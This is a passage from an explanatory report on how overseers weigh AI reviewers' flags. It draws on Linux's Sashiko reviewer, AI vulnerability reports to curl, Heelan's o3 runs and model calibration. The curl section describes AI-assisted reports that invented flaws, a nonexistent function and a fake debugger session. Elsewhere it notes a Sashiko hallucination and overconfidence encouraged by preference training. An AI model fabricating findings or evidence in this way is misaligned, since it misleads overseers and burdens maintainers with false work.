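| Ordinary code | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% | 1.9 |
| Scientific code, whole problem given as the task | 8 | 87.7% | 68.7% | 1.3 |
| Scientific code, one step given as the task | 8 | 72.8% | 36.0% | 2.0 |
| Scientific code, one step given as the task | 1 | 61.7% | 19.8% | 3.1 |
| Results, consistent false numbers only | 4 | 92% | 16% | 5.7 |
| Data | 4 | 46.4% | 2.9% | 16 |

The reviewer flagged far more scientific code than ordinary code, whether or not the code was faulty, partly because of how the task was worded. At first, Dong gave the reviewer the whole research problem although each program solved only one step of it, and the reviewer sometimes flagged the rest as missing. Naming the step as the task nearly halved the flags on correct code. An overseer who sees a burst of false alarms should check what task the reviewer was judging the work against. A flag from a single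 reading was also stronger evidence of a fault than one or more flags across eight readings.

In the study of results, a simple program that traced each reported number to its source flagged all 49 inconsistent reports. It caught none of the 25 consistent false numbers, because those numbers matched in every file. The AI reviewer caught 23 of them, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated that a quantity should be 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of the 23 flags were right by luck, because they rested on wrong calculations.

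The reviewer also flagged 12 of the 74 packages labeled sound. Dong read these flags and found that eight identified real mistakes in how the packages were made, such as a false statement about where the inputs came from. The other four were false alarms. As in Farrag's study, some apparent false positives came from errors in the answer key.

Given the data, a program that checked fixed rules caught 92 of the 140 faulty tables and flagged no sound ones. The reviewer caught 65, including 20 that the program missed, so together they caught 112. The reviewer did best where it could use knowledge of the subject. In one table, it argued that three atoms whose radii differed by up to 135 picometres could not have an average radius of 1.6. But it caught none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows, all of which the program caught. Duplicated rows always indicated a fault, but finding them meant comparing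 120 rows with one another.

These studies used small items, and the faults in the results and data were artificial. When a study required a judgment, such as whether an objection was sound, a model made it. An AI agent designed, ran and wrote up the studies under Dong's direction.

The low false-alarm rate on data was specific to one reviewer. The Anthropic model that had written the scientific programs flagged 67 of the 140 sound tables. At least 48 of those flags included a claim that the file contradicted, such as a wrong number of rows, so an overseer could have dismissed them by checking the file.

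## Sashiko and the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers and, through Android, most of its phones. Developers propose changes by emailing patches to public mailing lists. Other developers comment, and the maintainer of the relevant subsystem (a part of the kernel) decides whether to merge the patch. Developers also argue about reviews on these lists, so anyone can see how they treat an AI reviewer's flags when they have to act on them.

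*Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) announced a reviewer that reads every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several others. Roman Gushchin and colleagues at Google built it, Google pays for the computing, and the Linux Foundation owns the open-source project. When it launched in March 2026, Sashiko used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and published its reviews only on a website. It later began emailing them to lists that had opted in.

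### Eleven stages

The Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, the project's documentation, describes 11 stages in each review. In each of the first seven, the model examines a different aspect of the patch: its purpose and design, whether the code does what the author's description claims, execution order, memory use, locking, security and hardware handling. The eighth stage merges duplicate concerns. The ninth compares the remaining concerns with those the model has already dismissed, and drops any that fail a check against the code. In the tenth, the model filters out false alarms and rates the severity of what remains. The last stage turns the findings into a polite email with comments beside the relevant lines.

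An early stage of Sashiko's review can raise an intuitive flag that a later stage tests by reasoning. None of the 11 stages runs the patched kernel, so a finding usually reaches the patch's author without an independent check.

Sashiko's prompts grew out of *review prompts*, kernel developer Chris Mason's notes, which rated Claude Sonnet on different kinds of bug. Gushchin first used them almost unchanged but had trouble keeping the system stable. Switching to separate stages raised the share of bugs found by almost 10%. The prompts also contain knowledge about particular subsystems. Gushchin asks maintainers for short lists of ideas that are hard to grasp from the code, and thinks they should own these lists. Each item gives the model a cue it couldn't have found in the patch. Some subsystems have good lists and others don't, so Sashiko probably reviews some parts of the kernel better than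 others.

### A thousand bugs that people had missed

A developer who fixes a kernel bug normally adds a line beginning "Fixes:" that names the change that caused it. Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent, unfiltered bugs with such lines, and it found 53%, up from just over 30% a couple of months earlier. Gushchin credits the improvement to better models, subsystem prompts and review process, and points out that some of the remaining bugs, such as performance problems, are very hard or impossible to spot by reading code.

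The result shows that Sashiko adds something to human review, because it can find about half of the bugs that human reviewers miss. The documentation suggests that Sashiko is in some sense already better than people, since human reviewers had missed all 1,000 bugs in the test. But a bug that a reviewer catches never enters the kernel, so the test could not have included it. The human score therefore had to be zero, much as it had to be 50% in CRBugBench.

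The test didn't measure false alarms. After reading some reviews, Gushchin judged that Sashiko was "rarely dead wrong" but sometimes raised trivial points. The documentation puts false positives "well within 20% range" and calls most of them a gray zone. To measure the rate properly, Gushchin wanted a set of patches that experts had certified as perfect. Lorenzo Stoakes, a memory-management maintainer, replied that he doubted the kernel contains any.

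### Should authors have to answer?

Within days of the launch, two memory-management maintainers disagreed about what a Sashiko review should require people to do. They argued in replies to Stoakes's *[PATCH v2 0/9] mm/huge_memory* (2026), nine patches to tidy up one function. Andrew Morton, who merges the subsystem's patches, said he would not take a series until its author had resolved or "convincingly refuted" every question Sashiko raised. He would also wait if Sashiko had failed to apply the patches to its copy of the code. Morton's first rule is not to add bugs, and he thought a 50% hit rate justified checking the output, even if the subsystem merged less code as a result.

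Stoakes already used Sashiko and, in a later message, strongly supported AI review. He objected to requiring an answer to every finding. He had just spent a 13-hour day reworking three series, and Sashiko had failed to apply two of them, although they applied to the real code. A review of another series contained what he called a "silly hallucination" about one of the kernel's warning macros. Anyone can check that claim quickly by looking up the macro, but other findings were so complicated that only an expert could tell whether they mattered.

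The earlier rule for investigating a flag, *p* > *C*/*L*, helps explain why both positions were reasonable. Kernel bugs can be very damaging, so a flag with a 50% chance of being right is usually worth a look. But Morton was asking for convincing refutations, which an author has to write out and a maintainer has to judge. This raises *C*, and the extra work falls on people who were already overworked.

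Some developers also resented that AI review took priority over human review. Pedro Falcato found it "almost insulting" to require answers to an AI when the process did not require a review from a human expert. Stoakes counted 1,358 memory-management patches over six releases, the last still unfinished, and found that sub-maintainers had neither written nor approved 17% of them. Mike Rapoport, another maintainer, argued that if Morton would accept delays to reduce bugs, he should be equally willing to wait for human reviewers, who also notice code that will be hard to maintain. Alden's *The role of LLMs in patch review* (2026), LWN's account of the dispute, points out that many other parts of the kernel may face the same choice.

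### Hits per review and hits per comment

Morton supported his case by counting replies to emails in which he had mentioned Sashiko. Twenty-two authors said their patches needed changes, two said theirs did not, and one reply was unclear. A few others said different code needed changing, and 10 to 15 had not replied. He called this "a really high hit rate".

Stoakes answered that, with ten authors yet to reply, the rate was 22 out of 35, or 63%. More importantly, a hit meant only that at least one comment in the review was right. In his experience, about half of individual comments were valid.

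If a review contains *n* comments and each has an independent probability *p* of being right, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Comments in the review | At least one right, if each has a 50% chance | At least one right, if each has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 75% | 36% |
| 3 | 88% | 49% |
| 5 | 97% | 67% |

The hit rate per review therefore rises as reviews get longer, even when the comments get no better. A reviewer could reach a very high rate by listing every conceivable problem.

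The formula can also be used in reverse to compare the two maintainers' figures. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (bexelbie, 2026) extracted 466 findings from 204 reviews of memory-management patches, or about 2.3 each. For reviews of that length, 22 hits among the 25 authors who replied would imply that about 60% of comments are right. Stoakes's 22 out of 35, which counts every unanswered review as a miss, would imply about 35%. His own estimate of 50% falls between them. The calculation is rough because reviews vary in length, mistakes in one review may be related, and Morton chose which reviews to mention. But his count and Stoakes's experience are compatible, so their real disagreement was about how much work a flag should create when it has roughly even odds of being right.

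### Bugs that the author did not write

bexelbie, who works on Linux at Microsoft, suspected that something besides false alarms was annoying people. Sashiko reads the code around a patch, so it can flag old bugs that the patch's author had nothing to do with. To see how often this happens, bexelbie used a program that sorted the 466 findings by their wording.

About 72% of the findings concerned the submitted change and 12% its interaction with existing code. Another 9% described bugs that were already there, and the rest fitted no category. The old bugs were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they took up 28% of the text on average and more than three-quarters of it in a few cases. Most patch authors saw none, but bexelbie observes that those who did became the person who had been told about somebody else's bug.

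Flags about old bugs can be valuable. In a message that Stoakes answered in June 2026, Kiryl Shutsemau presented fixes for six old bugs that Sashiko had flagged while reviewing a new memory feature. Reviewers had asked for the fixes to be separate from the feature. An overseer could likewise record an old bug as a separate task, without requiring the author to fix it before the new patch can go in.

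bexelbie also tested whether the same old bug kept appearing in review after review until somebody fixed it. Across 16 subsystems, only one pair of findings had sufficiently similar text, and both came from similar patches by the same author. Comparing text could miss one bug described in two different ways, but repeated flags were probably not a major source of the complaints.

These figures describe what a review gives people to read, not whether its findings are correct. A program can recognise phrases such as "not introduced by this patch", but only someone who knows the code can judge whether the alleged bug exists.

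### What developers wrote back

Kernel developers discussed the state of AI patch review at a 2026 summit, in a session that Gushchin and Mason led with two others. According to LWN's *Reviewing kernel patches with LLMs* (2026), they had so much to say that the discussion continued in a second session later that day.

Much of the evidence on whether Sashiko's findings are right comes from developers' replies, as in Morton's count. As with other records of acceptance, developers may accept a wrong finding or reject a correct one. A public reply is still better evidence than a thumbs-up, because other developers can read it and object. Checking a random sample of findings, including some that nobody answered, would show how reliable the replies are.

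Another problem is that developers who stop reading Sashiko's reviews no longer reply with evidence against them. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, complained that 80% to 90% of Sashiko's findings were false positives and said that he had stopped reading the reviews. Guenter Roeck replied that 80% to 90% of the findings he had seen were true, and that he trusted them significantly more than human reviews. Matthew Brost, who works on graphics, told Morton in *Re: [PATCH 7.2 v16 00/13] khugepaged* that about half of the findings in that area were right, and that even the wrong ones helped people question their assumptions.

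All three may be accurately describing their own part of the kernel. Sashiko's expertise could well vary by subsystem, because the code, the prompts and the base rate of bugs all differ. An overseer should therefore give more weight to Sashiko's record in their own subsystem than to its average across the kernel.

The developers may also have used different definitions of a false positive. In a follow-up, bexelbie (2026) tried to define one as a comment that leads to no code change, but gave up because a question can reveal work for later or increase confidence in the patch. In *Everyone insane or what?*, pbonzini (2026) describes a patch series on which Sashiko found six things worth changing. Another of its reports was correct about the code but described a situation that could not yet arise. One developer might call that report a false alarm, while another might add a code comment to warn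 whoever changes the code next.

Human reviewers ask unnecessary questions too, but they usually learn from the answers. Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer who opposes making authors act on AI reviews, argues that a bot does not learn from the conversation. People can partly make up for this by adjusting the prompts. Mason did this by hand after reading replies to AI reviews in several subsystems, and Gushchin wants to extend the work to the remaining subsystems. This gives the system feedback if the replies are sound, but it could also teach the system to drop correct flags that developers dismissed.

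bexelbie suggests letting experienced contributors reject a flag because it seems wrong to them, without having to prove it. A record of those rejections would show them if bugs later turned up where they had trusted their instinct. This is a sensible arrangement for experts who know the code well, because it takes advantage of their practice and gives them feedback that they might otherwise miss.

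### Reading the severe findings first

Gushchin and Stoakes disagreed about several things in March, but both thought that developers should concentrate on critical and high-severity findings. Stoakes added that a sub-maintainer should be able to confirm such a finding without spending too much time. Severe bugs do the most harm when missed, so these findings are worth checking even when they are less likely to be right.

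Severe findings aren't necessarily accurate, since a reviewer can easily invent serious bugs. Sashiko's severe findings may be accurate more often than its minor ones because a claim of memory corruption or a crash includes a chain of events that the later stages can trace through the code. Minor complaints often depend on taste.

For ordinary findings, Coverity, an older bug-finding program, provides a comparison. According to pm215, a reader replying under pbonzini's comment, its makers aimed to keep false positives below 20% of reports and considered anything above 30% bad because people stop paying attention. The estimate in Sashiko's documentation, within 20%, would meet that standard, while Stoakes's 50% would be well above even the 30% limit. pbonzini is willing to tolerate a higher rate from Sashiko, which can understand more of the surrounding code.

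An overseer who reads only severe findings will miss real bugs that the model has rated too low. Authors can read the full list before asking others for a review, while maintainers with little time can read only the severe findings. Gushchin considered a similar approach, sending authors everything and copying maintainers only when there were serious concerns.

### Where Sashiko struggles

Large patch sets are one of Sashiko's known weak spots. A patch in a long series may make sense only when read with a much earlier or later one, and the model has to find that connection among many distractions.

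Sashiko also tends to take at face value the commit messages in which authors describe their patches. Its second stage compares the code with the message, which can expose a mismatch but can't show that the message is true. Morton asked whether Sashiko could drop a question once the author had justified the code in a later version, and Gushchin planned to let it read earlier versions and the discussion. Authors would then not have to answer the same question twice, but Sashiko could also drop a correct flag because of a confident but mistaken explanation. An overseer should therefore check the explanation when the alleged bug is serious.

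Drivers are difficult to review for a different reason: the device's specification determines which values a driver should write to control it. If the model has not seen the specification, the patch may not reliably show whether those values are correct. The model can compare the code with drivers for similar devices, but a resemblance is weak evidence when the new device works differently. Supplying the specification or testing on the device would help more than asking for another reading.

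Sashiko can also produce different findings when it reviews the same patch twice. If every run had an independent 53% chance of catching each bug, two runs would catch 78% of them. The real gain is probably much smaller, because a bug that Sashiko misses once is likely one it often misses. In CRBugBench, pooling repeated reviews by one model added little.

This variation makes it hard for authors to know when they have finished. If a flag disappears after a revision, the author may have fixed the bug, or the second run may have missed it. New flags may also appear, which David Hildenbrand, another memory-management maintainer, found particularly annoying. Stoakes worried that requiring authors to answer every finding would keep a series in "perpetual flux". Authors can avoid some of this by checking each original flag against the revised code themselves and using a new review only to look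 for further bugs.

### From Torvalds's intervention to November

In July 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over the kernel, joined the argument. *Linus Torvalds Says Linux Kernel Is Not an Anti-AI Project* (Virtualization Review, 2026) reports that he was answering a comment that a position under discussion seemed broadly opposed to language models. He wrote that AI was clearly useful and that people who objected could start their own version of Linux or "just walk away" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In an earlier message, quoted by irogers, he said that even an unnecessary Sashiko flag likely has a reason behind it.

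In his message, Torvalds ruled out a general rejection of AI tools but didn't say how many of Sashiko's questions an author must answer. In *AI in Linux*, DeVault (2026) argues that objectors could once avoid AI by refusing to write code with it, but contributors increasingly have to deal with AI reviews of their work. DeVault accepts that the reviews may contain many good insights, and objects mainly to the social and environmental harms of AI.

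By then, reviewers were also struggling with the number of patches. In an August message that davidgerard quotes, a kernel maintainer said they were "completely overwhelmed" and thanked Meta for paying for several leading models to review each patch. They said this removed some hallucinations. Using several models can't remove mistakes that the models share, and discarding every finding that only one model makes would also lose some real bugs. In October, Posch (2026) reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the kernel no longer required developers to label AI-assisted code.

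In November 2026, Gushchin and Brewer argued in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* that code review, not code generation, has always limited the speed of large open-source projects. Coding agents therefore don't speed up development on their own, however good their code is. Similarly, if reviewers' time is the bottleneck, an AI reviewer's flag helps only when it saves them more time than they spend checking it, or when it prevents a bug serious enough to justify the extra time.

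## Vulnerability reports to curl and other open-source projects

Kernel developers invited Sashiko to review their patches, but the maintainers of curl, a program and software library for transferring data over networks, had to cope with AI flags from strangers. Curl has about 180,000 lines of C code and runs in up to 30 billion installations, including phones, cars and televisions. Its maintainers put reports of vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) ahead of almost all other work. From 2019 they also paid a bug bounty to people who reported real ones. According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, a minor flaw earned $500 and a critical one up to $10,000.

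### A report that looked better than average

In December 2023 a user claimed to have found a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol that lets two computers exchange messages over an open connection. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Stenberg (2024), in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, recalls that the report was neat, detailed and in proper English, and that it proposed a fix. The user also had a decent reputation on HackerOne, the website where curl received such reports. Stenberg thought the report looked better than the average first report.

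Nineteen minutes later, he had read the code three times without finding the overflow. He asked the user where it happened, got several answers that contained more made-up details, and closed the report that afternoon.

A reader commenting on Stenberg's post suggested that the code's use of strcpy had prompted the report. This C function copies text without checking that it fits and has caused many real overflows, but here nearby code had already made the necessary checks. If the reader is right, a language model had presented an intuitive flag as a finished investigation.

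Stenberg summarized the problem as "Better crap is worse," because maintainers can reject a clumsy false report in moments but have to study a fluent one as carefully as a real one. Clear prose, technical detail and a proposed fix used to be reasonable signs that a reporter had understood the code, but a language model can produce all three for a flaw that doesn't exist.

In May 2025 another user sent a false report of an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's main protocol. The report included a demonstration program and, as evidence of a test, output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. A copy of the report, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (2025), also contains a rule for detecting the attack, advice on defending against it and a risk summary. The supposedly vulnerable function did not exist in curl. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume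 AI vulnerability reports*, adds that the reported crash did not happen and that the debugger session was made up.

Stenberg thinks he wasted far too much time on this report. A pasted record of a test is only the reporter's word until the recipient independently repeats the test. Here, searching the code for the function's name would have been enough of a check.

### One real report in twenty

That same month, Stenberg began asking every reporter whether they had used AI and banning anyone who sent what the team judged to be "slop" (careless AI output). In a message quoted by Willison (2025), he said the project had yet to see a valid security report made with AI help. The question worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting to using AI. Banned users could also open new accounts.

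According to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), only about 5% of the reports curl had received in 2025 by early July were genuine vulnerabilities, down from above 15% in earlier years. About 20% of the 2025 reports were AI slop, which is too few to explain the fall, since removing them all would have raised the genuine share only to about 6%. Stenberg suspects that AI also misled the people who submitted many of the other bad reports, but less visibly. He also thinks earlier reporters may have found the easy bugs, which would have lowered the base rate.

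Three or four people each spent half an hour to three hours on every report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. With one genuine vulnerability in every 20 reports, the team spent 30 to 240 hours per vulnerability. At the earlier rate of 15%, the same effort per report would have come to 10 to 80 hours. Some members of the security team had only about three hours a week for curl.

The sender bore almost none of this burden. A 1% chance of a $500 reward is worth $5 on average, which may justify a few minutes with a chatbot even though the recipients lose hours. Calling a flaw critical takes no extra effort and could raise the reward, which Stenberg believes is why so many reports did so.

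Curl ended the rewards on January 31, 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg said he hoped to remove the incentive to submit invented flaws. He acknowledged that money might not fully explain the rise in reports, because other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had not seen a similar one. On February 4 he wrote that early data suggested ending the bounty might make little difference.

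### The lists that led to fixes

By then AI had also helped curl a great deal. The first accurate report that appeared to involve AI came in August 2025 from Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent built to find unknown vulnerabilities. In September, security researcher Joshua Rogers correctly reported another flaw. Rogers told the Swedish news site etn.se that he had hesitated to write to curl because he feared being wrong and ending up in its "hall of shame".

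Stenberg asked how Rogers had found the problem, then asked for the full, unreviewed list. It contained more than 200 possible issues, mostly from ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. Stenberg writes in *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) that he and his colleague Stefan Eissing worked through the list in a couple of days, and that the project merged about 50 fixes. Rogers sent two more lists, and Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle sent about 20 issues, bringing the total to more than 400.

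One of these flags concerned a memory leak in curl's code for logging in to a server. If a message had the wrong length, the function returned at line 207, before the memory was freed at line 215, so each such exit leaked a little memory. The bug had been there for over a decade. The flag didn't need a crash as evidence because an expert could confirm it by reading about ten lines of code, where every step was visible.

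The lists were not obviously more accurate than ordinary reports. Of the 415 reports that curl had received by January 2024, 64 were confirmed vulnerabilities and another 77 typically turned out to be ordinary bugs, so about 34% identified something real. The 50 fixes from Rogers's first list, none of them for a critical bug, amount to at most 25% of the list. This comparison is a little unfair to the list, because many of the rejected items were real but too minor to fix, and Stenberg found few complete false alarms. The 25% also can't be compared with the 5% from 2025, which counts only vulnerabilities.

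The large difference was in how long each item took to check. If the two maintainers each worked two eight-hour days on the first list, they spent a combined total of about ten minutes on each item, compared with at least an hour and a half for a normal report. They had asked for a list of suspicions, so they could drop an item without writing a long reply or arguing about its severity.

The tool, the people and the incentives all differed from those behind the slop. ZeroPath could examine all of curl's source code, including parts for systems that the project's other analysers could not check, while many of the bad reports came from people who had given a chatbot some code and forwarded the answer. Rogers recounts in *Retrospective* that he had tried several scanners on code with known vulnerabilities, so he had some idea of which ones worked. He also had a reputation to lose. He did not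 review every item on the list himself, and Stenberg and Eissing, who knew the code far better than any outsider, did most of the filtering.

### One known bug and a hundred runs

An experiment from May 2025 shows what an expert could get from a noisy tool. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025), security researcher Sean Heelan describes testing OpenAI's o3 model on the Linux kernel code that shares files over a network. He had already found a use-after-free there by hand. He gave o3 the roughly 3,300 lines needed to understand the bug, told it to look for use-after-frees, and asked it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. He ran the same request 100 times.

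| Code supplied | Runs | Found the known bug | Reported no bug | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 3,300 lines | 100 | 8 | 66 | 28 |
| About 12,000 lines | 100 | 1 | not given | not given |

The first row adds up to 102, so one of Heelan's counts may be slightly off. About 22% of o3's reports were right (8 of 36), but every run used code that contained a bug, and that share would be lower where flawed code is rarer. Repeating the request helped Heelan more than it would help someone without his knowledge. At 8% per run, ten runs have a 57% chance of finding the bug at least once, but they also produce about three false reports that somebody has to recognise as false.

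When given about 12,000 lines of code, o3 found the known bug only once. Among the other reports, Heelan noticed a similar bug that was new to him, and this is the vulnerability in his title. He estimated the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50. The extra code gave o3 more real bugs to find and many more chances to make mistakes.

One of o3's correct reports also showed Heelan that his planned fix for the first bug would not have been enough. When he reread the earlier results, he saw that some had identified the same weakness in the fix. He wasn't sure he would have noticed this in normal work, because with so many false reports he might not have read each one carefully. False flags can therefore waste overseers' time and cause them to miss correct flags.

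Replying to a reader, Heelan argued that it wouldn't matter if a model produced 99% nonsense, as long as some mechanism could verify its findings and filter out the bad ones. He did this checking himself in his own experiment. The next step was to automate more of it.

### Making the program fail

An AI system can often prove that a suspected bug is real by making the program misbehave. If it suspects a memory error, it prepares an input that should trigger the error, then runs the program in an isolated environment with a tool that stops the program when it uses memory incorrectly. If nothing happens, the system can revise its theory or drop the flag. If the program fails, the system saves the input so that anyone can reproduce the failure and check whether a later repair fixed it.

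Like any independent check, the method works however the reviewer reached its suspicion, so it suits systems that run without people. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams' AI tools searched real projects, including curl, for planted vulnerabilities. The tools worked without human intervention, so nobody judged whether a finding sounded convincing.

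Curl's maintainers saw the strength and limits of this approach when they enrolled in OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. In November 2026 it sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, each with a reproducer, a small program or set of steps that triggers the problem. The table compares the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) with two earlier sets of flags.

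| Flags | Total | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports up to January 2024 | 415 | 64 (15%) | 77 (19%) | 274 (66%) |
| Anthropic's Mythos model, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) | 4 (9%) |

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but a vulnerability in only five (11%). Its precision therefore depends heavily on whether a flag is taken to mean a problem or a vulnerability. A reproducer shows that a program does something unexpected, but it can't show that an attacker could benefit or that anyone would ever use curl in the odd way required. Curl had also raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, which lowered the 11% somewhat.

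One of the 45 findings had the issue backwards, and its recommended change would have introduced the vulnerability it described. A maintainer who trusted this finding because 41 of the others were sound would have made curl less safe.

A scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model shows why an overseer should ask how a finding was confirmed. Anthropic had at first restricted the model because of its skill at finding security flaws, and someone with access ran the scan. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) recounts that curl's security team agreed with one after several hours of work. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were behaviour that curl's documentation already warned about. The scan had confirmed each finding by rereading the source code, which would not reveal that the documented behaviour was intended.

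Mythos also reported about 20 bugs that it did not classify as vulnerabilities, with barely any false alarms. Earlier AI tools had led to more fixes, but they searched the code when it still contained more bugs that were easy to find. Counting findings is therefore a poor way to compare tools that review the same project one after another.

A good reproducer matters most when the flaw is serious. In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years and included a complete environment for reproducing it. The team confirmed the flaw within hours, and Stenberg moved up the next release to fix it.

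### Fewer false reports and more work

In October 2026 Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring. Curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports in the preceding months. All of them had involved AI to some extent, and most described something real. By April, according to a summary on daily.dev, the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to about 15% or 16%, while the number of reports had doubled again.

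Better models probably explain most of this improvement. Most reporters were still strangers, and ending the bounty had little visible effect at first. But the bounty may have attracted some careless reporters who took a few months to lose interest, so the timing can't separate the two causes.

The workload grew even though the quality improved. In mid-October curl received about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of October 24, 2026. Even at the lowest 2025 estimate of the time per report, reading them would have taken 15 hours of combined work a day. According to his slides from the same month, a single issue takes hours to days. Better reports take longer to assess because they raise harder questions. Different people also run similar tools on the same code, so maintainers receive duplicates.

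The slides list more than two dozen other overloaded projects, including Firefox, Django, Wireshark and the Linux kernel. They also quote an estimate from the company Contrast Security for a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. An AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers spend 30 minutes assessing each finding would cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan. The estimate assumes that every finding gets that much attention, which an overseer with limited time would not give.

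curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because the team could work on features and documentation again. In October, when many reports were again arriving, the project made all but the most serious ones public. Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this would not reduce the work for each report but might spread it among more people. The project accepted the risk that attackers would learn of minor flaws slightly earlier.

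Many of the flaws in AI reports are real, so maintainers can't solve the problem by ignoring them. By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, only six fewer than its bounty had paid for in almost seven years. But many of the bugs AI finds are ones no user has ever run into, and Stenberg said curl might reconsider its place in OSS Scanner if the findings remained so trivial.

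### What a good write-up is worth

Polish is evidence that a report describes a real flaw only if real reports are more likely to be polished than false ones. Suppose that 15% of reports are real, and that 80% of the real ones are polished but only 20% of the false ones are. Polish then multiplies the odds that a report is real by four, raising the chance from 15% to about 41%. If AI writes all the reports and 95% of both kinds are polished, the chance stays at 15%.

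These figures are invented, but curl's experience fits the second case. Writing a detailed report used to take effort that few people would spend on a nonexistent vulnerability. Now it takes almost none, so an overseer should give little weight to a report's length, confident language or professional layout. A proposed fix is slightly better evidence if it can be tested, but the WebSocket report also included a proposed fix.

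The overseer can reasonably ask the sender to show that the flaw is real. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks people to explain the issue briefly and clearly in their own words. Someone who can't do that may not understand what they are sending. The report should also identify the exact version and lines of code. The overseer can check these in moments, and doing so would have exposed the false HTTP/3 report.

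When someone sends an unsolicited claim of a serious flaw, maintainers can fairly ask for a reproducer as well, and run it in isolation before reading a long explanation. Building a reproducer used to be among the hardest parts of a report, but Stenberg says it now takes only a prompt or two. A missing reproducer is therefore a stronger reason for doubt than it was in 2023, at least for a fault that should be easy to trigger. Curl already applies a similar rule to proposed code changes, which must pass about 200 automated jobs before a person spends time on them.

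An absolute rule would miss real bugs. The decade-old memory leak needed only a short argument, and o3 could not run code when it reported Heelan's new bug, which depended on the timing of two connections. When a fault is hard to reproduce, the sender can instead give a chain of steps that the overseer can check against the code, and an expert can stop at the first false step. An overseer who has asked for a list of suspicions, as Stenberg did, can accept much less evidence for each item, because dismissing one takes only a few minutes.

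## Language models asked how sure they are

An overseer who has no reproducer and no time to build one still needs to estimate *p*, the chance that a flag is right. There are three common ways to get an estimate from the model that raised the flag.

One way to gauge a model's confidence is to read the probability it assigns to its answer. A language model writes in small units called tokens, and before writing each one it calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt allows only "flaw" or "no flaw", the probability of "flaw" can serve as the model's confidence that there is a flaw. Some of the largest companies hide these probabilities from customers. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, notes that Claude models never returned them and that Google's Gemini stopped with version 3.1 Pro. Decision models, a new type that resembles the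 Bongard model described earlier, choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each.

The overseer can also ask the model how confident it is, though the form of the question matters. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been unsure. The model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words and 80% of the time when it had to give a number.

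Finally, the overseer can run the same review several times and count how often a flag appears. A flag that appears in seven of ten runs then has a confidence of 70%.

### Calibration and ranking

An AI reviewer's confidence is calibrated if its flags are right as often as its stated confidence implies. For example, if engineers check 100 flags that it gave 80% confidence, about 80 should turn out to be right.

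| Reviewer | Stated confidence | Flags | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| A | 60% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| B | 40% | 100 | 40 | 40% |

Reviewer A's confidence is 30 points too high in one group and 40 points too high in the other. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of flags in each group. It is 35 points, or 0.35, for Reviewer A and zero for Reviewer B.

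But an engineer with time to check 50 flags would find 30 real flaws in A's top group and only about 20 among B's flags, because B gives every flag the same confidence. A is better at ranking right flags above wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking, called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right flag has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A scores 0.71 and B scores 0.5, the same as chance.

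A reviewer can therefore rank well without being well calibrated, or the reverse. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found models that, like A, were good at ranking and badly calibrated. An overseer can use the ranking to decide which flags to check first, but calibration matters for deciding whether a flag is worth checking at all, because applying the rule *p* > *C*/*L* requires a realistic *p*.

### What preference training did

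In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. The models could also propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. But models trained to predict which questions they could answer were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

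A year later, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that training on human preferences had damaged the model's calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found the same pattern in three versions of a small Mistral model. The original version and one trained further on example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences.

Learning to predict text probably teaches a model to give accurate probabilities, because training penalizes it for putting too much probability on the wrong word. Preference training, however, can reward an answer just for sounding sure.

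### How newer models do

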